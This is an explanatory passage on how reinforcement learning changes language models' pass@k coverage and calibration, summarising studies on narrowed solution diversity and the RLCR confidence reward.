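Training can change how widely a model searches as well as how confident it is. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. If one correct attempt counts as success, its average success rate is 30% with one attempt per problem and 97% with ten. Another model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. It averages 45% with one attempt but only 50% with ten.

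For any single problem, a higher $p$ raises pass@k at every $k$. Average coverage can therefore fall only if the model becomes less likely to solve some problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

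With so many attempts, a base model could reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the base model's coverage there.

Lower randomness only partly explains the trained model's lower coverage. When the researchers raised its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which was fine-tuned on traces from a stronger model, had higher coverage than its base model at every $k$ they tested.

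### Whether training must narrow coverage

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise the strongest objection in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, where they argue that falling average coverage can hide real gains because most training goes to problems the model can already solve.

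Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one of them succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 rounds, most of the benefit came early. Between rounds 5 and 20, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

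After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The newly solved problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of them.

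Their intervention is more convincing. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct attempts to reinforce, this training can only make the wrong ones less likely, which leaves more probability for other approaches.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that models can also gain coverage by performing familiar steps more reliably. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.08% of attempts and has only an 18% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Raising each step's accuracy to 90%, without teaching the model any new kind of step, increases the success rate to 12% per attempt and makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain.

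Later work still finds losses in coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces them to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a right one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, but it also cites work in which prolonged reinforcement learning kept the trained model ahead of the base model. Overall, the evidence suggests that narrower coverage is a common but avoidable result of the standard recipe.

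When a task asks for every right answer, a model can lose answer coverage before its pass@k falls. If a timetable problem has six valid schedules, ordinary training gives the same reward for any of them. A model that always writes the same valid schedule has a perfect pass@k and an answer coverage of one sixth. According to Chen and colleagues, training keeps concentrating the model on fewer right solutions even after its success rate on a problem has stopped rising, which would cause this loss of coverage.

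### Different rewards at similar lengths

Damani and colleagues also tested how much of RLCR's improvement came from writing more. They told the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis and asked the ordinarily trained model to write one. This gave two pairs of models, and within each pair the traces were of similar length but the training rewards differed.

| Reward | Uncertainty analysis | HotpotQA: tokens | Accuracy | ECE | Other domains: tokens | ECE |
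|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 142 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 179 | 0.26 |
| Right answers only | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 221 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 300 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, switching from the ordinary reward to RLCR's while keeping length roughly equal lowered ECE by 0.28 without the analysis and 0.31 with it. Adding the analysis more than doubled the length but lowered ECE by only 0.03 under the ordinary reward and 0.06 under RLCR's. In other domains, changing the reward still had about three to four times as much effect as adding the analysis. RLCR without the analysis was also far better calibrated than the ordinarily trained model with it, although RLCR's trace on HotpotQA was half as long.

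The ordinarily trained model was not trained to state confidence or analyse its uncertainty, so the comparison probably understates how much a longer analysis could help a model trained to write one. All these traces are also very short by the standards of reasoning models. Wang and colleagues tested longer traces, but they varied the preparation for RLCR, not the reward. On AIME 2026, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, their fine-tuning stage cut RLCR's ECE from 0.227 to 0.110 at similar accuracy. It also lowered ECE at every other token limit they tested.

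The uncertainty analysis may add little because the solution already contains most of its information. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, using either ordinary traces or RLCR traces with the stated confidence removed. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR traces, but a seven-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with both.
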